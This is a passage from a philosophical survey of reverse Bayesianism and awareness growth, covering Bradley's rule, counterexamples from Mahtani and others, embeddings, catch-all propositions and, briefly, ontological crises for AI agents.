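The film case fits this description well. In the first step, the cinema-goer's credence in easy language is 0.5. Her credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given hard language, so her overall credence in a thriller stays at 0.5. In the second step, she considers what she knows about the owner and raises her credence in easy language to 0.8. Her conditional credences stay rigid, and Jeffrey's rule raises her credence in a thriller to 0.62.

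Steele and Stefánsson had already considered a similar reply and rejected it as "unmotivated". Nothing happens between the two steps. She knew about the owner all along, so it is unclear why she would ever have given easy language a credence of 0.5. A second step with no new evidence would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning.

This objection would be stronger against a theory of ideal agents, but Bradley is writing about limited people, who often think of a possibility first and work out its implications later. Romanovskiy (2022), in the Amsterdam master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, likewise accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but keeps it as part of a wider procedure for revising credences.

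However, the reply makes the rule much weaker, because the rule no longer determines what the cinema-goer should believe once she has finished thinking. If the second step can change only her credence in easy language, the rule still constrains her, because 0.5 must be a weighted average of her credence in a thriller given easy language and her credence in a thriller given hard language. Those credences could not be 0.9 and 0.6, for example. If the second step can change any of her credences, even that constraint disappears.

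In *Unforeseen Evidence*, the economist Evan Piermont (2021) gives a model with a stricter second step. The agent must extend her old credences to the larger algebra and then conditionalise on what she has learned. In his example, a patient has disease A, B or C, and his credences in them are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests exclude the second. If he first splits his credence in C evenly between the variants, his credences become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Removing the second variant and rescaling gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C instead of twice. The patient has an obvious reason to take the second step, because the doctor has given him new information.

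Piermont proves that in this model the ratio of the probabilities of two old propositions can change only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of them. The cinema-goer rules out nothing, since she still gives hard language a probability of 0.2. Her probability must therefore stay at 0.5, so her move to 0.62 cannot be an extension followed by ordinary conditionalisation. To accommodate the move, Bradley needs a second step like Jeffrey's, even though no new evidence prompts it.

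If she instead became certain that the language was easy, Piermont's model would let her credence in a thriller end up anywhere strictly between 0 and 1, because her old credences don't limit how strongly easy language is correlated with thrillers. Yet at 99% confidence in easy language, she must keep her credence in a thriller at exactly 0.5. Piermont defends the freedom at certainty by comparing such evidence to a paradigm shift. But a tiny increase in confidence shouldn't make so much difference, which suggests that strict conditionalisation is the wrong second step for this case.

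His model handles expansions by applying the same test conditional on the old space, and the party case passes it without a second step. He also agrees with Steele and Stefánsson that awareness alone can be informative. For example, one card player thinks another is irrational because her moves make no sense under the rules. Then he discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing definite about the rules of either, but he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing sensibly.

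### Do the arguments for conditionalisation carry over?

One could also defend Bradley's rule by adapting the arguments that people who depart from conditionalisation can expect worse decisions or less accurate beliefs. Pettigrew tries six of these arguments, in three pairs. Each pair has one argument about practical payoffs and one about the epistemic value of credences, such as their accuracy.

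The first pair of arguments relies on the expected value of plans for changing one's credences. Calculating that value requires the agent to have credences about what she might learn, and she has none about possibilities that have not occurred to her. These arguments therefore do not constrain how her credences should change when her awareness grows.

The second pair requires her present credences to be a weighted average of the ones she might adopt under her plan. Pettigrew shows how little this excludes. In one example, someone has credence 1/2 that her friend Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. She plans to raise her credence in "right" to 7/12 if she comes to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise her credence in "left" to 7/12 if she comes to divide the right. This bizarre plan meets the requirement because her present credences are an average of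 the planned ones.

The third pair uses her old credences to choose the new ones directly. In a refinement, the best choice by the standard of her old credences is to keep them, as Bradley says. In an expansion, her old credences can't provide a standard for choosing, because they don't cover all the possibilities. The arguments therefore support Bradley's rule for refinements, where the film case counts against it, but not for expansions, where the examples make it look more plausible.

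Pettigrew adds that even the third pair has force only while the agent's old credences still have authority for her. Suppose she has no information about Jan and gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He thinks she may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as she would have done had she known of them from the start. That raises "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2, which breaks Bradley's rule. The example is weaker than the film case, since the number of names for a political position is little evidence of how many people hold it. If she then divided conservatives in two and spread her credence evenly again, "liberal" would fall to 2/5.

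The disruption is usually local, so Jan's politics give her no reason to revise her beliefs about white rhinos. But Pettigrew holds that no norm determines when a credence should lose its authority. If he is right, someone who departs from Bradley's rule can always say that her credences had lost their authority, and nobody could call her irrational.

The economist Schipper (2025) also models this kind of loss of confidence in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. The agent is slightly unsure of her own credences. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the view that the right credence in rain is 1/2, and 0.1 to the view that it is 2/3. She adopts whichever view is most probable, so her credence in rain is 1/2. When she thinks of humidity, she has to extend each view to cover it. She considers ten ways of extending the first, each with a probability of 0.09, and one way of extending the second,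 with a probability of 0.1. That extension is now the most probable view, so her credence in rain rises to 2/3, although each extension obeys reverse Bayesianism.

Schipper says this can count as either a criticism or a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism. The jump depends on the agent adopting the single most probable view. If she averaged over the views instead, her credence in rain would be about 0.52 both before and after she thought of humidity.

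## Which old proposition is which in the new space

To apply Bradley's rule, an agent has to know which propositions in her new algebra correspond to the old ones. In the weather and horse-race examples this is obvious, because "cold and rainy" means the same before and after she thinks of mist. Mahtani found everyday cases in which an old proposition has two possible counterparts, and the agent's new credences depend on which one she picks.

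### The singer in the shower and the coin

You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. In the morning you hear singing from the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5, since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant, who could be the singer.

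Your credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" were equal, so the ratio rule keeps them equal, which is possible only if this other tenant gets zero. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other doesn't help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every possibility, so they stay at 0.5 each. "The landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, and the other tenant still gets zero. You also can't start the other tenant at zero and raise the credence in a second step, because conditionalisation never raises a credence of zero.

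Mahtani also tried the rule that Steele and Stefánsson proposed in a draft, which preserves a ratio only when the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the two propositions. If the other tenant is singing, neither the landlord nor Bob is, so the growth counts as irrelevant to that pair and your credences in them must stay equal. It is relevant to "the landlord" versus "a tenant", so that ratio can change. If you give the other tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and your credence in a tenant rises to 0.6. This seems sensible, since there may now be two tenants but still only one landlord.

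Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of heads, tails and the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The lion corresponds to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, the restricted rule again requires 0.4 for heads and 0.4 for the lion, which makes tails 0.6. But the coin is fair, so the 0.2 should come entirely from the lion.

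| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge | Any tenant or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| After, sensible for the flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After, sensible for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Awareness Rigidity, the principle that Steele and Stefánsson consider as a replacement for the ratio rule, also gives the wrong answer for the coin. "Heads or tails" and "heads or lion" both used to cover every possibility, but "heads or lion" now covers fewer possibilities, so it is the proposition they call T*. Given T*, heads must keep its credence of 0.5, which makes heads and the lion equally probable again. Steele and Stefánsson designed the principle for pure expansions and pure refinements, and the coin case is neither, because adding Stonehenge refines the division into heads and tails but expands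 the division into heads and lion. Mahtani argues that these mixed cases are very common, because people often know of only one way something can happen before they discover others.

The two cases have the same logical form and starting credences but require different answers. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the ratio rule will get both right.

### Choosing an embedding first

Bradley calls the objection "completely sound" and gives a general version of it. Suppose propositions L and R exclude each other and at first cover every possibility, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A new possibility M, distinct from both, then gets 0.2. Keeping the ratio of L to R gives L 0.48 and R 0.32. But keeping the ratio of L to "not L" leaves L at 0.6, just as it would have left cold rain at 0.4 in the weather example. Both ratios can stay the same only if M gets zero.

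Bradley's formula avoids this contradiction by conditioning on the old domain D, but the agent then has to decide what D is. For the coin, D could be "heads or lion" or "heads or tails". If Stonehenge has probability 0.2, the formula gives heads a probability of 0.4 with the first choice and 0.5 with the second.

Bradley takes a repair from a 2020 manuscript by Joe Roussos, in which the agent chooses an embedding before she applies the rule. The old algebra contains four propositions: L, R, "L or R" and the contradiction. The new one, built from the three possibilities l, m and r, contains eight. An embedding assigns each old proposition its own counterpart in the new algebra and preserves "and" and "or", though not always "not". Bradley describes two embeddings, both of which map the old contradiction to the new one.

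| | Extension embedding | Refinement embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of L | l | l |
| Counterpart of R | r | m or r |
| Counterpart of "L or R" (the old domain) | l or r | l or m or r |
| New credence in l, if m gets 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| New credence in r, if m gets 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

Each embedding gives consistent credences. The contradiction arose from using both at once, which made both r and "m or r" counterparts of R. A third embedding, in which L corresponds to "l or m" and R to r, would suit a coin that turned out to have a second design on the heads side.

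Bradley thinks the extension embedding is intuitively right for the flat example and the refinement embedding for the coin example. In the flat example, "Bob" is then the counterpart of the old proposition that Bob, the only tenant, is singing. "A tenant" has become a broader proposition with no old counterpart, so its credence can rise to 0.6. In the coin example, "tails" is the counterpart of the old proposition, and "lion" has become a narrower proposition.

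This repair could make the rule too easy to satisfy. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions, reverse Bayesianism would have no content. In their relativity example, Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar defence of the rule, that physicists' claims about the speed of light became different propositions once Einstein's theory was known. They reject this as ad hoc and think it more natural to say that the physicists were considering the same claims throughout. Bradley's repair is stricter because every old proposition must have exactly one counterpart, but an agent who could choose any embedding could still avoid many unwelcome results.

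### What could justify the choice

Bradley says that the rule still needs a more substantial account of the grounds for choosing one embedding over another. Roussos (2024) gives a formal model of how an agent distinguishes propositions within one state of awareness and identifies them across two. He uses it to reformulate reverse Bayesianism so that it can handle cases like Mahtani's. In the model, the agent decides which propositions to identify. Roussos proposes that she do this conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of her awareness that the discovery has not disturbed. He works this out for a special case and describes the proposal as partial.

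It is circular to choose the refinement embedding for the coin because you can see that tails should stay at 0.5, since Bradley's rule then only gives you back the answer you started with. The choice needs some other basis, and the reasons behind your old credences are a natural candidate. You gave tails 0.5 because a fair coin has two sides, regardless of the engraving. You gave Bob 0.5 because you could think of two people who might be singing, and now you can think of three.

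A change to the flat example supports this. Suppose the landlord uses the shower on alternate mornings and leaves it to his tenants on the others, and you have forgotten whose morning it is. Your old credences are the same as before, but now "a tenant" should stay at 0.5 however many tenants there are, so the refinement embedding is the right one. If you are unsure whether there is such an arrangement, and you give the other tenant 0.2, your credence in the landlord could reasonably be between 0.4 and 0.5, which neither embedding gives on its own.

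The right embedding therefore depends on information that the old credences do not contain. Bradley and Mahtani agree that solving the problem requires more information than reverse Bayesianism uses, but disagree about where that information comes from.

### Attitudes to possibilities you have not considered

Mahtani thinks you already had an attitude to the possibility of another tenant before you consciously thought of it. Suppose you run the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord to fix the water because "Bob and I are your tenants". If this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, you will be only mildly surprised. If you are a close friend of both men, know their small flat well and have never heard of anyone else living there, you will be astonished. Another tenant had not occurred to you in either version. Mahtani argues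 that if you also had no attitude to the possibility, there is no good psychological explanation for why your reactions differ.

She suggests that the attitude is dispositional, meaning that it consists in or causes tendencies to react in certain ways, such as accepting a bet or being surprised. It might be a credence you had all along, in which case many supposed examples of unawareness are not really examples of it. Ordinary conditionalisation could then explain both of her cases. Something in the singer's voice might bring another tenant to mind and also be evidence that a tenant is singing, so your credence that a tenant is singing rises. Seeing a different coin with Stonehenge on it is no evidence about how this one will land, so your credence in tails stays the same.

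But possibilities also occur to people without any new evidence. Mahtani admits that changes of credence in such cases are a challenge for Bayesians generally, and says that her explanation is only a sketch. The argument from surprise is also open to question. Your beliefs about communal housing, or about how much your friends tell you, might be enough to make you surprised when the singer shouts, without any earlier attitude to this particular possibility.

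Bradley's main reply is that a disposition to bet does not justify a credence. Suppose he has never heard of a quetzal, but is disposed to accept even odds on any proposition about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q". He is therefore disposed to bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. This disposition does not show that he already has the corresponding credence, or that he should adopt it when he learns that there are quetzals. He cannot rationally assess what the bet is worth, and betting dispositions indicate credences only when a person can do that.

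The reply works well against the idea that any betting disposition is a credence. It is less effective against Mahtani's explanation of the flat, because you know a lot about shared flats and could reasonably estimate how likely it is that there is another tenant. Bradley says that other versions of her view would fail for much the same reason as the betting version, but he does not go through them. Mahtani does not apply her account to radically new concepts.

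### Is every new possibility a refinement?

Another response is to deny that matching old propositions to new ones is a problem. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) that all awareness growth is refinement, and that apparent expansion splits a catch-all, a proposition meaning "something other than the possibilities I can name".

In de Canson's example, someone receives a wrapped book. She thinks it might be a novel or a book of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Suppose her credences are 0.5 for a novel, 0.3 for poems and 0.2 for something else. When she learns what short stories are, she might divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for stories and 0.05 for anything else. "Novel" and "poems" remain in the algebra, so she doesn't need to look for their counterparts.

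The argument for including the catch-all is that an algebra is closed under negation, so if the recipient has a credence in "a novel or poems", she must also have one in its negation, which is the catch-all. On the orthodox view that de Canson defends, the proposition that covers all possibilities is necessarily true and does not change when somebody hears about a new genre. "A novel or poems" is not necessarily true, so its negation is a real possibility. She therefore needs the catch-all even if her awareness never grows.

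The usual objection is that nobody can sensibly assign a credence to "something else", such as a theory that no one has thought of. De Canson replies that people often have relevant evidence. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is probably something more unusual than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the current ones to fail too. Propositions with names can also be hard to assess, for example for someone who has heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity but understands neither.

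Catch-alls would change the description of Mahtani's cases. Before you thought of another tenant, you would already have had some credence that someone other than the landlord and Bob was singing, and "a tenant" would never have been equivalent to "Bob". But in Mahtani's story you gave 0.5 to each man. If those were your credences, the catch-all had credence zero, and splitting it would leave nothing for the other tenant. De Canson would have to say that the story misdescribes your state of mind.

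Combining this view with Bradley's rule would also cause problems. In a refinement the rule keeps every old credence fixed, so a new theory could never get more credence than the catch-all had. If physicists had given 0.05 to "some other theory", they could give relativity at most 0.05 until they had a further reason to raise it. The surprise-party case would also become a counterexample to the rule, because the party would only split "some other reason" for the visit, and your credence in an affair could not fall. De Canson defends a way of representing awareness growth and does not rely on Bradley's rule, so these are problems only for someone who wants both.

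Steele and Stefánsson call the catch-all model "far more elegant" than their own, but they doubt that it makes sense from the agent's point of view. To understand "everything else", she would seem to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, and by assumption she can't describe some of them. They concede that abstractness comes in degrees and that people can have credences in propositions they can't fully spell out. But they still object that a model should not assume a catch-all, because rationality does not obviously require everyone to have one. Romanovskiy similarly concludes that an agent may include a catch-all, provided she does not assign it a definite prior credence, but that the arguments that she must always include one fail.

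*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) instead uses "shadow propositions" to represent the agent's sense that she may be missing something. They stand in for her vague conception of the propositions she is unaware of. She understands that such propositions may exist, but she cannot put them into words or reason about them directly.

### When the old concepts do not survive

An embedding requires the old propositions to have counterparts, and a change in basic concepts can make them hard to find. Suppose a physicist before Einstein had a credence of 0.7 that two distant flashes happened at the same time. In special relativity, whether they did depends on the observer's motion. She could match her old proposition with "at the same time for an observer on Earth" and apply Bradley's rule. Her old credences about the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, are harder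 to match. If she still thinks the ether might exist, she can keep those propositions alongside the new ones. If she drops the concept, propositions about different speeds no longer have separate counterparts, so her old algebra as a whole cannot be embedded in the new one.

The literature on Bradley's rule contains little about cases where people replace one concept with another. In Bradley's example, the ancient Egyptians simply lack the concept of a smartphone. Steele and Stefánsson say that awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities, but in their model the agent keeps all her old basic propositions and adds new ones.

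Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses a related problem for AI systems. An agent's ontology, in his sense, is the model of the world it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent adopts a new model. Bradley's rule is about credences rather than goals, but the agent still needs a way to translate its old concepts into its new ones, and it must find that translation before it can apply the rule.
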